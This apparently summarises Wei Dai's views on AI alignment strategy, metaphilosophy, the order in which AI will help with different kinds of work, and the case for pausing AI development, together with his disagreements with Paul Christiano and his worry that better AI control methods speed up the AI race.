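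Dai also expects AI to help most, or earliest, with activities that people understand well, such as scientific computing, finding proofs and playing chess, and to help with moral philosophy near the end. That order would be especially awkward for a logical prior, because the system would get better at proving theorems before it got better at choosing a prior. By the time it could choose well, it would already know many of the facts it might have wanted to treat as coin flips. Christiano thought Dai overestimated how unevenly AI would help, though he didn't hold that view firmly.

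In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai recalls repeatedly accusing Yudkowsky and academic philosophers of being too sure of their philosophical reasoning. In more recent comments, he says that solving these problems seems to need at least a breakthrough in metaphilosophy, the study of how philosophy works. The breakthrough would have to identify the right way to reflect on subjects such as values, and be so convincing that everyone came to agree with it.

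Another participant understood Dai's first choice to be a pause in AI development, combined with enhancing human intelligence. This is the main point on which Dai disagrees with Christiano, who had said that if people leave such problems to a later, wiser civilisation, the only option they really lose is giving up technology or seriously slowing it down. Christiano didn't find that option very attractive or feasible. For Dai, losing it could mean losing the best chance to solve the problems in time.

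Others are more hopeful about waiting until AI can help. Some argue that an aligned AI will probably be an assistant with no philosophical views of its own to act on, so people can use it to think more clearly. Critics worry that even a well-meaning assistant could lead people to wrong conclusions. Dai wants more philosophers to explain the problems in terms that AI researchers and decision-makers can follow. They need not try to solve the problems directly, which he considers very hard.

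Better methods of controlling AI might not leave more time for the choice either. In *All of Wei Dai's Comments + Replies*, Dai warns that these methods make AI more economically useful, which speeds up the AI race and makes a pause harder. He expects people to use the controlled systems to help control more powerful ones, which would prolong the situation but make it more fragile. A researcher in the same discussion hopes instead for AIs that help preserve people's long-term options, including philosophical ones.
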